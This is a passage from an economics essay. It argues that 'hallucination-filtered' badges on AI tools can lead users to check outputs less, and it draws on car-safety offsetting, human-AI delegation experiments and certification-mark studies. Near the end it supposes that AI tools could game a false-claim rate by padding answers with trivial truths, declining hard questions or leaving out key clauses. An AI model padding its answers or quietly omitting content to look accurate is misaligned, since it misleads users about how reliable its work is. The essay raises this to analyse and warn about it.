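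Suppose a user always catches the 5 obvious errors out of 10, and the filter removes 3 of those same 5. If she checks exactly as before, 5 errors get through, just as they did without the filter. If she relaxes slightly and misses one of the two remaining obvious errors, 6 get through. Under random checking, she could have cut her checks from 50% to 29% before more errors got through than without the filter, but here she has no margin. The result for strong filters still holds, because a filter that removes 6 of the 10 errors leaves only 4, whichever ones they are.

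Filters can also share blind spots with the model they check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI can make measured verification look stable while errors common to both systems accumulate. A vendor whose test set missed those shared errors would report an r that is too high.

Finally, people may use a filtered tool more, or for riskier work. A filter that removes 60% of errors leaves the total number unchanged if the user makes 2.5 times as many queries and checks the same share of claims. Riskier work can also more than offset the filter's benefit. If the filter cuts ten errors to four, but each error loses the user 200 minutes instead of 50, the total loss rises from 500 minutes to 800. Users also benefit from the extra work they do with the tool, so a rise in errors doesn't by itself mean the filter leaves them worse off.

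### Offsetting behaviour

Economists have argued over the same problem in car safety for half a century. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Lave and Weber proposed in 1970 that drivers take more risks when their cars are safer, and Sam Peltzman published the first rigorous test of the idea in 1975, using the American safety rules of the 1960s. Robertson's 1977 paper, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, reports Peltzman's conclusion that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

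Most later work on ordinary drivers found a smaller effect. Robertson pointed to studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering benefit appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Most of these tests used national or regional totals, which makes it difficult to separate drivers' reactions from other changes on the roads.

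Motor racing provides the clearest case of full offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Racing drivers gain more from speed than commuters do, so it makes sense that they would trade more of their extra safety for it. By the same logic, a filter should reduce checking most among people whose income depends on getting through a lot of work.

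In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says that critics accept that drivers respond to safety rules but disagree about how much. He also rejects the idea that his research was ever an argument against seat belts. The evidence from cars makes it likely that users will check AI outputs somewhat less when a filter is in place, but it doesn't justify assuming that the drop in checking will cancel the filter's benefit.

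Less checking may also be a good thing. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* points out that driving more intensely saves time, which a count of deaths and injuries omits. A user who checks less because fewer claims are wrong also gains something. In Peltzman's account, though, the people who benefited from the faster driving were not the ones who died from it. Similarly, a lawyer who skips a check saves her own time but leaves much of the risk with her client. If an error costs 50 in total but costs her only 20, she will stop checking once the error rate is below 5%. At an error rate of 4.3%, she over-relies on the output even if she has read the label correctly.

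### Rational reasons to check too little

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the consequences of this split. A worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result, while the employer has more at stake in getting it right. The worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Small changes can make workers switch abruptly between these options, for example from manual work straight to unchecked delegation.

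A better AI system can then lower the quality of the work, because people who are bad at spotting AI errors may delegate tasks they used to do well by hand. If workers also overestimate the system, as someone who misread a filter label would, more of them will delegate in this way. To show how the model could use real data, Huang and colleagues take the records of one clinician reading 38 patient cases. Alone, the clinician got 44.7% of the cases completely right, in an average of 172 seconds. With AI help, the clinician got 39.5% completely right, in an average of 117 seconds. These results can't be generalized to other clinicians, but they fit the pattern of faster and worse work that the model allows.

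Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler choice, in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem independently. The person should accept if

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ/(γ + β),

where the two probabilities are the chances of being right, λ is the cost of effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. With an effort cost of 1 and a total of 50 at stake, the last term is 2 percentage points, the same break-even figure as in the checking rule. Someone who would be right 90% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right 88% of the time.

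Holstein and colleagues call this over-reliance because the person defers to a less accurate adviser. Under the definition used here, it is not over-reliance, provided the person bears the whole loss, because two points of accuracy are not worth the effort. Participants in experiments often play for a few pence, so they may also decide that the extra accuracy is not worth the effort.

An experiment by Holstein and colleagues suggests that payoffs strongly affect how much people rely on AI. They had 180 people classify 30 distorted photographs with AI advice, and paid some of them a bonus for correct answers reached independently. Over-reliance fell and accuracy improved when the bonus applied only to images on which the AI was unsure, but participants sacrificed accuracy to pursue the bonus when it applied to every image.

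### The recruiter experiment and a later test

The best-known evidence that better AI makes people less careful is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability. The applicants' scores on an international skills test had already measured that ability. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI tool that was right more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and their instructions stated its accuracy. They also practised with the tool on eight applications, with feedback, before judging the 32 that counted.

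Dell'Acqua's prediction came from a version of the checking rule. In the model, a recruiter can make an effort to be certain of the right decision, and does so only if the AI's recommendation leaves enough doubt. Every decision is right if the AI is useless, because all recruiters make the effort, or if it is perfect, because no effort is needed. When the AI is somewhere in between, recruiters save effort and let some errors through. A moderately better AI can therefore make decisions less accurate.

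The results support the prediction only weakly. Recruiters followed the 85% tool about 74% of the time and the 75% tool about 53% of the time. Collins (2024) calculates from the results in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters made the right interview decision in 72.3% of cases without AI, 74.4% with the better tool and 75.4% with the worse one. The difference between the two tools could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

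The effect on effort was clearer, though it doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters without AI and those with the 85% tool both spent about 20 seconds on each application, while those with the 75% tool spent nine or ten seconds more. So the weaker tool made people work harder, but there is little sign that the better one made them work less than they would have alone. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 retrospective from the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for these numbers.

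Collins raises two further objections. First, recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the better tool, so their main mistake was overriding it too often. Second, the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They said the better tool performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one "well" with "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the numbers made no difference and that any real effect came from the words. That would be a problem for filters, because vendors have more control over how they describe a filter than over its error rate.

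A later and more thorough test, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), found a similar but small effect on effort. Online participants were paid to judge whether statements were true, and saw the probability of truth that GPT-4o, then a leading model, assigned to each. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own judgement. The information more than made up for the lost effort, so participants decided more accurately when shown the AI's full assessment than when it was hidden. Acemoglu (2026) describes this outcome as possible even where AI replaces human effort, with people making less effort because they can now decide well without trying.

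Agarwal and colleagues also found that participants gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They would have done better by following the AI when it was confident. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same pattern in baggage screening, face matching and medical diagnosis, where people assisted by a highly accurate system often do worse than the system alone.

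Dell'Acqua told participants the tools' real accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues showed calibrated probabilities, so statements rated 70% likely were true about 70% of the time. Both experiments therefore measure how effort responds to accurate information about an AI system. A label such as "hallucination-filtered" gives no error rate, so how much less buyers check depends on the rate they assume.

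## How buyers read quality marks

Shoppers, too, have to guess how much quality lies behind certification marks, the seals, badges and grades that show a product has met some standard. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to these marks by comparing sales of the same product with and without one. Few studies have also measured how much better the marked products are, which is needed to judge whether buyers respond too strongly.

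### Gaining and losing a badge

The cleanest evidence comes from eBay's British site, which introduced a "Top Rated Seller" ribbon in September 2009. To earn it, a seller needed at least 98% positive feedback, an average of 4.6 out of 5 on buyers' detailed ratings, and almost no ratings of 1 or 2. eBay reassessed sellers on the 20th of each month, so the same seller might list the same item at the same price with the ribbon one week and without it the next. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) makes such comparisons using 16.3 million listings from 22,801 sellers.

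The ribbon raised the chance of a sale by 2.2 percentage points, from a base of 27%, partly because eBay also moved badged listings up its search results. Apart from this effect, the ribbon made a sale about 7% more likely and was worth about 7% of the price to buyers, or 89p on a typical £14 item.

Buyers had good reason to respond to the badge, because eBay could see how often a seller received very low ratings, while buyers saw only averages, which were high for nearly everyone. But a seller who loses the badge may have slipped only slightly, to just below the cut-off. Demand then drops by 7% even though the service has hardly changed, because buyers can't see how close the seller is to the cut-off. Elfenbein and colleagues measured what buyers chose, but did not test whether badged sellers' service was better by enough to justify the premium.

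The ribbon's effect was about 50% larger in product categories where few listings had it than in categories where many did. Elfenbein and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose reliable sellers get 99% of orders right and unreliable ones 90%. If half the sellers in a category are reliable, a buyer who knows nothing else expects 94.5% of orders to go well, and a ribbon that proves reliability adds 4.5 points. If nine in ten are reliable, she expects 98.1%, and the ribbon adds less than one point.

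A long public record serves the same purpose as a badge. The ribbon's effect was 45% larger for sellers with relatively short feedback records than for those with long ones.

Airbnb's badges had similar effects. Airbnb Plus, which the company awarded to homes it had inspected, raised the weekly bookings of certified homes by about 6.8%. *Market Design Choices, Racial Discrimination, and Equitable Microentrepreneurship in Digital Marketplaces* compares hosts on either side of the cut-off for another badge, Superhost, and finds that Black hosts gained 1.5 times as much from it as other hosts. A badge thus seems to help sellers most when buyers would otherwise doubt them, fairly or not.

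Some of the gain comes at other sellers' expense. *When Certification Backfires* compares Los Angeles, where Airbnb launched Plus, with San Diego, where it did not. Uncertified homes in Los Angeles lost revenue after the launch, although nothing about them had changed. The loss was smaller where guests had other signs of quality. On eBay, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of badged listings cut an unbadged seller's chance of a sale by 0.4 percentage points. It cut a badged seller's chance by nearly twice as much. If AI buyers behave like Airbnb guests, a vendor whose model makes few errors but who advertises no filter could lose customers to a vendor with a badge and a worse model.

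### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to display in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspections to tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

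In cities where display was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and those with a B or C did not do detectably worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led customers to think display was compulsory everywhere, so they took a missing card to mean that inspectors had not yet visited. Customers who believed this could not penalise a restaurant for hiding a bad grade. Buyers of AI tools may be equally slow to notice a missing figure, such as the starting error rate that AWS left out of its "over 75%" claim.

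Besides these effects on choice, Jin and Leslie reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but this result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. It found that a severe salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California around 1994, just before the original data started, so admissions were already falling when grading began. The original method also found the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

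Jin and Leslie replied that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though not with the rest of southern California. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removes the evidence of an effect. The critics have the stronger case, because the rest of southern California is the fairer comparison, having gone through the same outbreak. They did not re-examine the revenue figures. The grades changed where people spent money, but there is no good evidence that they reduced illness.

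An A also became less distinctive. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003. Kitchens may well have become cleaner, but Jin and Leslie also found signs that inspectors were rounding scores of 89 up to 90, the minimum for an A.

### Misjudging what a score means

Even a precise score can mislead people who don't know what scores are normal. San Francisco rates restaurant hygiene from 0 to 100, but more than 99% of routine inspections end with a score of 71 or higher, and 59% with a score above 90. In *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, Kim and Martin (2021) asked 1,149 Californians to guess how many restaurants in each score range had a high-risk violation, and paid them a bonus for accurate guesses.

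Participants greatly overestimated the safety of restaurants scoring between 71 and 85, and underestimated the safety of those scoring above 95. They also overestimated how well restaurants compared with their competitors, most of all for scores between 86 and 90. A likely reason is that 80 out of 100 sounds like a decent mark to anyone who doesn't know that most restaurants score above 90.

The errors did not cancel out. Kim and Martin estimate that with correct beliefs, people would have offered $2.87 less for a meal at their usual restaurant, where they typically spent about $21. Showing participants how scores were distributed closed $0.81 of this gap, and adding a description of what the scores meant closed $0.87. The description made people more worried about every score, including the top ones, which they had already judged too harshly. The study measured beliefs and stated willingness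 to pay, so it doesn't show what people would do at a restaurant.

The way a score is presented also affects how buyers respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that posted San Francisco's restaurant scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants below a cut-off score fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added a warning message to restaurants below that cut-off, and intentions fell by a further 9%. The message mostly repeated what the score already implied, so some users had either not noticed the score or not understood that it was bad.

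### When a label replaces the details

A simple mark can help people who would otherwise ignore a product's quality, but it can also lead others to stop reading the details. Researchers can test both effects with Energy Star, the American government's mark for energy-efficient appliances, because refrigerators must also carry a yellow label showing their yearly electricity use and running cost. That cost is based on the national average price of electricity, but local prices in 2008 ranged from 3 to 42 cents per kilowatt-hour, so buyers have to look up their local price to calculate their own cost.

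Suppose the calculation would save a buyer $30 on electricity but take $20 worth of her time, while choosing a model with the star would save her $15 and take no time. She would do the calculation if there were no star and come out $10 ahead, but with the star she skips it and comes out $15 ahead, even though she buys a less efficient refrigerator. That is a sensible choice if she values the star correctly, but if she thinks it is worth much more than $15, she may pass over a cheaper or more efficient model.

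In April 2008, the government tightened the standard, and 1,278 of the 2,524 refrigerator models on the market lost their star without any change to the machines. More models lost it in 2010 after a testing error. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used a large retailer's sales records from this period to estimate how many buyers responded to the star, to local running costs, or to neither.

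| Household income | Respond to running cost | Respond to the star | Respond to neither | What star users pay for it, beyond energy savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The sums in the last column are large. In 2008, certified models used an average of 68 kilowatt-hours a year less than uncertified ones. At the average electricity price, that saves about $8 a year, or roughly $140 over the 18 years that Houde assumes a refrigerator lasts. Star users paid an extra amount for the star itself that was larger than these lifetime savings.

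Some of them may enjoy owning a product they think of as green, which is not a mistake. Others may believe that certified refrigerators are better made, though the star doesn't certify build quality. Houde acknowledges that purchase data can't separate these two explanations. He also inferred the three groups from purchases, using a statistical model, because nobody recorded which labels buyers read.

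Houde calculates that buyers would be a few dollars better off without the star if manufacturers kept selling the same models. Buyers are also better off without it in a simulation published by E2e, a university research project on energy efficiency, where manufacturers respond by offering more models that go well beyond the standard. Both results depend on modelling assumptions, and the sums are small. In an earlier version of the study, Houde (2014) put the loss from imperfect information at $12 to $17 per refrigerator.

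A filter badge could divide users in the same way. Someone who never opens the source isn't giving up careful reading because of the badge, and may even choose a better tool because of it. But if the shop owner sees the badge and decides not to look up the clause in her lease, she is relying on worse information than the lease would have given her.

### Reading more into a mark than it covers

Buyers may also credit a product with qualities that nobody tested. For *The impact of health claims on consumer search and product evaluation outcomes*, Roe and colleagues (1999) interviewed shoppers in malls about food packages, some with health or nutrient claims. The claims made shoppers more likely to read only the front of the package and skip the nutrition panel. Shoppers also rated a product with a claim higher on health qualities that the claim did not mention. The study measured beliefs and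 how people searched for information, not what they ate or whether it harmed them.

American regulators restricted even true statements because of this risk. According to the FTC, the country's consumer-protection agency, food-labelling rules prohibited all health claims on products high in a beneficial nutrient such as fibre or calcium but also high in sodium, saturated fat or cholesterol. An accurate claim about the fibre could still give shoppers a false impression of the food.

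Consumers make similar mistakes with web seals, which are images a site may display after an outside organisation has checked, for example, its security or privacy practices. *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) cites a study from 2000 in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the organisation behind a seal approved of the site's business practices. This finding, too, is about what consumers believed. Web seals were new at the time, so the share could be quite different today.

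The shop owner could easily make the same kind of error with "hallucination-filtered", taking it to mean that the summary is true and not just faithful to the lease. The food study is the closest parallel because its shoppers both believed too much and looked at less of the evidence.

### Buyers who ignore or distrust marks

Many buyers ignore quality marks. Houde estimates that between 27% and 45% of refrigerator buyers responded to neither the star nor the running cost. Kim and Martin mention research by Jin and Sorensen in which published ratings of health plans affected only a small fraction of people's choices. Elfenbein and colleagues cite a childcare study by Xiao in which certification had little effect on demand when providers already supplied other information about their quality.

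The average effect can therefore be small even when a few buyers respond very strongly. When Houde analysed the refrigerator sales as if all buyers in an income group were alike, the star appeared to be worth only $30 to $57. When the analysis allowed for different types of buyer, the star was worth between $163 and $430 to those who used it and nothing to everyone else. The 7% premium on eBay could likewise come from all buyers responding a little or from a minority responding a lot. This matters for over-reliance because a badge that has no effect on most users could still mislead the few who take it seriously.

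Other buyers notice a mark and trust the site less because of it. Lins and colleagues ran an online experiment with 757 participants on when this happens. People became sceptical when they thought a seal did not match the site's real quality, or that the organisation behind the seal was incompetent, dishonest or biased. Sceptical participants suspected the site of trying to manipulate them, trusted it less and felt less protected. Lins and colleagues also mention a 2017 survey in which some consumers trusted a website less if it displayed a seal.

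The experiment measured beliefs, not purchases, and it explains how scepticism arises but not how common it is. Lins and colleagues also give a reason to discount some of the favourable evidence on seals, since they point out that earlier studies often used well-known seals and introduced them positively to participants. A filter badge is usually the vendor's claim about its own product, so a sceptical buyer has more reason to doubt it than a seal from an independent body. Lawyers who have read about "hallucination-free" tools giving made-up support for their answers may discount the next such promise even if the product has improved, in which case they would under-rely on it.

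### From a badge to a filter label

The eBay results suggest that a filter label should matter most when the vendor is new, few competitors offer a filter, and buyers expect unfiltered answers to be poor. If most AI tools come to advertise filtering, the label should matter less. The research on hygiene scores and food claims also suggests that some users will misjudge how much the filter removes and which errors it covers.

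This research is less useful for predicting how much people will check. In most of the studies, people chose a product whose quality they usually had no practical way to check. A grade in a restaurant window can't reduce how much a diner checks, because she can't inspect the kitchen anyway, but the user of an AI summary can often open the source. Only the food and refrigerator studies gave people more detailed information that they could consult or ignore, and both suggest that a simple mark leads some people to use less of it.

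AI users also have more chances to learn from experience. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field, Dranove and Jin (2010) explain that buyers learn little from experience when they buy something rarely, like heart surgery, or can't tell whether the product caused a bad outcome. Someone who uses an AI tool every day sees hundreds of answers. Kim and Martin expect people to form correct beliefs about a rating when feedback is repeated and clear, and a programmer whose generated code keeps crashing will soon stop believing a label that overstates its quality.

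Feedback is much less clear when errors stay hidden. Suppose 4.3% of a tool's claims are wrong. A user who checks one claim in five, and spots half the errors in those she checks, will notice an error in about 0.4% of the claims she reads. If she judges the tool by the errors she has noticed, her experience will seem to confirm a label she has read as "1% wrong". Before Los Angeles restaurants had grade cards, diners' spending did not respond to changes in a kitchen's hygiene, even though they had been eating out for years. The shop owner will get even less practice, since she may ask about her lease only once, and she would discover a wrong notice period only when her landlord objected.

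## Why marks come to promise more than they measure

A buyer who can't learn a filter's quality from experience depends on what the vendor chooses to publish. Economists have argued that such voluntary disclosure should be enough, because competition should force nearly every seller to reveal its product's quality.

### Why silence should give a seller away

Suppose three vendors sell filters that leave 1%, 4% and 10% of claims wrong. Buyers know the three rates but not which vendor has which. If no vendor publishes its rate, buyers expect the average, 5%, from each. The best vendor therefore gains by publishing its 1%. Buyers now expect 7% from the other two, so the vendor with 4% gains by publishing too, and buyers can work out that the remaining vendor's rate is 10%. Economists call this unravelling. In the versions that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981, every seller but the worst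 discloses, so governments don't need to require disclosure.

Dranove and Jin list the assumptions this result needs, including that quality lies on a single scale, that sellers know their own quality and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers assume the worst of any seller who keeps quiet. Real buyers often don't assume the worst. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the bottle. The fattiest dressings lost significant sales once the figure had to appear.

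Maricopa County in Arizona comes closer to the textbook conditions. Since 2011, its restaurants have chosen just before each surprise inspection whether the county should post their letter grade online. Posting is free, and anyone can look up the violations either way. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin et al., 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and that 49% of the restaurants that declined would have earned an A. Among A restaurants, the cleaner ones were less likely to post. The researchers think these restaurants stayed silent to set themselves apart from mediocre ones that were eager to show a grade.

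If good sellers sometimes stay silent too, buyers can't safely treat silence as bad news, and bad sellers benefit. Buyers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

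Filters break several of the assumptions. They can be partial in rate, scope or conditions, so there is no single scale for comparing them, and buyers don't know what residual error rates are normal. A vendor may not know its own rate either. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, describe a result by Dye (1985) that if some sellers have never measured their quality, sellers with bad results can hide among them. The shop owner can't tell whether the maker of her lease tool never tested it on amended leases, or tested it and withheld the result.

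Forcing vendors to publish every test might not solve this. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose discourages sellers from investigating their own products, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. No study has examined whether filter vendors avoid tests for this reason.

### When the seller pays for the grade

An outside certifier could publish what vendors leave out, but certifiers often earn their money from the sellers they judge. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, models a monopoly certifier that decides how much to tell buyers. In a range of settings, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

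An extreme example shows why sellers would pay for such an uninformative mark. Suppose products are worth anything from £0 to £100 to buyers, with an average of £50, and buyers assume that an unmarked product is worthless. The certifier gives its mark to anyone who pays £49. A marked product sells for £50, so even the maker of a £100 product would rather pay and keep £1 than sell unmarked for nothing. Every seller buys the mark, so it gives buyers no information about quality, and the certifier keeps £49 of every £50 they spend. Evidence from Maricopa and the laboratory suggests that buyers are less harsh on unmarked products than this, which leaves real certifiers with less power.

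A certifier may also use a simple pass mark without meaning to mislead anyone. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that a certifier that only wants to inform the public may still hide exact scores, because more sellers then apply. In one version of the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose applying costs a seller as much as 40 points of quality are worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply, and buyers assume that everyone else is around 40. With a pass mark of 50, buyers assume that certified products are around 75 and the rest around 25. Passing is then worth 50 points, which is more than the cost of applying, so every seller above 50 applies. The average squared error in buyers' estimates falls by about half, even though the certifier reveals less about each seller it certifies.

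Real labels fit this explanation. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, and only 5 gave exact or finely divided grades. All 5 mandatory labels they found gave such grades. So a bare "hallucination-filtered" badge is not in itself a sign of bad faith, and a pass mark could be quite informative if someone other than the vendor set a demanding standard.

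Credit ratings provide a direct test of whether payment affects the grade. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during this period. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because the study compared ratings of the same bonds, safer bonds are unlikely to explain the rise. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or whose credit quality was lower, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

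The evidence suggests that payment by issuers pushed ratings up, but it may also have made them more useful. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. One possible reason is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired. A tester hired by an AI vendor might likewise be more generous than an outsider but see more of the system.

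Competition between certifiers has mixed effects. In Lizzeri's model, it can lead to full disclosure. But Dranove and Jin cite a study in which corporate bond ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained business. They also cite evidence that car emissions testers may issue favourable results to win repeat customers.

Many filter vendors, including AWS, publish figures from their own tests, so the seller is also the certifier. The vendor pays no certification fee, but it still gains from a flattering result. The main restraint is the risk to its reputation, which is small when customers rarely discover the errors they missed.

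### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe ran the best-known "trust" seal on the early web. Companies paid up to $7,999 a year to display the seal, typically on registration and checkout pages. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer than others.

He started with about 530,000 of the most popular websites, ranked by a large American internet provider, and looked up which ones TRUSTe had certified. To see how the sites behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in every web form it found and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

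Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less.

TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which gave SiteAdvisor more to flag. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant. It also held when he allowed for a site's popularity and type.

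He explains the result as adverse selection, in which the worst candidates have the most to gain from applying. A site with something to hide can gain a lot from a seal that a famous shop hardly needs. Strict checks would keep such a site out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

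Edelman also applied the latest safety ratings to TRUSTe's old membership lists. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could exploit because users were slow to notice the change in membership.

BBBOnLine, a competing privacy seal, had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and pass a detailed evaluation. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. With so few cases, its lower rate could be due to chance, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate favoured the other sites, so the result doesn't prove that strict checks produced a better-than-average group. The checks were also slow.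 BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. Edelman had named four certified sites as examples of bad practice. TRUSTe replied that two had since left the programme, that a third had never been certified but was on the membership list because of a database error, and that the fourth would have to submit its software for a new kind of review.

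Edelman, who disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two departed sites had held the seal for at least 13 and 8 months. He also named six sites closely related to the third that seemed to be on the list through the same database error. Even on the assumption most favourable to TRUSTe, that all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would leave 43 of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate elsewhere.

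TRUSTe had a better point about scope. Its rules concerned privacy, and a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. But visitors tended to take the seal as a sign of good business practice in general, and TRUSTe's marketing quoted a customer saying that it "built confidence", but its terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. There was a similar gap between LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise and its small print.

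Adverse selection could affect filters too, because a vendor whose model makes many errors has more reason to advertise a filter than one whose model makes few. But filtered tools may still be better on average, because a filter removes some errors, while a seal can leave a site as bad as before. No study seems to have settled this. Researchers could copy Edelman's method by asking tools with and without the badge the same questions and comparing the errors that remain.

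### Improving the score instead of the product

Even an honest certifier can measure only some aspects of quality, and sellers may then neglect the others. America's Nursing Home Quality Initiative collects many measures of care but publishes only some of them. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Lu, which found that care got worse on the unpublished measures after publication began. Care improved on the published measures, but by too little to rule out chance. Lu found no evidence that homes had put more resources into care, which suggests that they had moved effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones.

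Sellers can also improve a score by choosing their customers. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, adjusted imperfectly for how ill the patients were. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very ill ones, of whom 20% die. The overall death rate is 3.8%. The surgeon can cut it to 2% by turning away the very ill patients, without operating any better. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects of publishing these rates, using national records of older patients who might need heart surgery. They found that hospitals and surgeons had become more selective about patients, care used more resources, and outcomes were worse, particularly for sicker patients.

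Others cheat. Jacob and Levitt searched Chicago's test results for sudden jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common after 1996, when the city began holding schools accountable for low scores.

Published measures can also work as intended. Amendments to American law in 1996 made water suppliers report contaminant levels to the public, and larger utilities had to mail the reports to their customers. In Massachusetts, Bennear and Olmstead found that the mailing requirement reduced these utilities' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Because disclosure was compulsory, this is better evidence for mandatory reporting than for voluntary badges. It also helped that the published figure was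 close to what customers cared about, since lowering contaminant levels makes water safer. For voluntary marks, the support is more theoretical. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) shows that a certifier gives sellers more reason to raise quality, though not as much as if buyers could see everything.

An AI tool can have a lower rate of false claims without being more useful to its users. If customers compared filters by this rate, a vendor could lower it by adding harmless true statements instead of removing errors. For example, an answer with one false claim among ten has a rate of 10%. Adding ten trivial truths, such as "the lease is in writing", cuts the rate to about 5% and leaves the false claim in place. The vendor could also decline difficult questions, since an empty answer is conventionally counted as error-free, or leave out a lease's break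 clause, since omissions don't count as false claims. These are predictions from how the measure works, and there is no study of whether vendors do any of this.

### What a filter vendor can choose

A vendor that tests its own filter decides which questions to ask, what counts as an error, and whether to count claims or whole answers. Suppose the maker of the lease tool tests it on 50 simple leases and 50 complicated ones, and each filtered summary contains ten claims. Of the 1,000 claims, 40 lack support in the lease, and 10 of those 40 contradict it outright. The 40 are spread over 24 summaries. The simple leases account for only 2 of the contradictions. The vendor could then advertise any of these figures:

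| Leases tested | What counts as an error | Unit | Errors | Advertised success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
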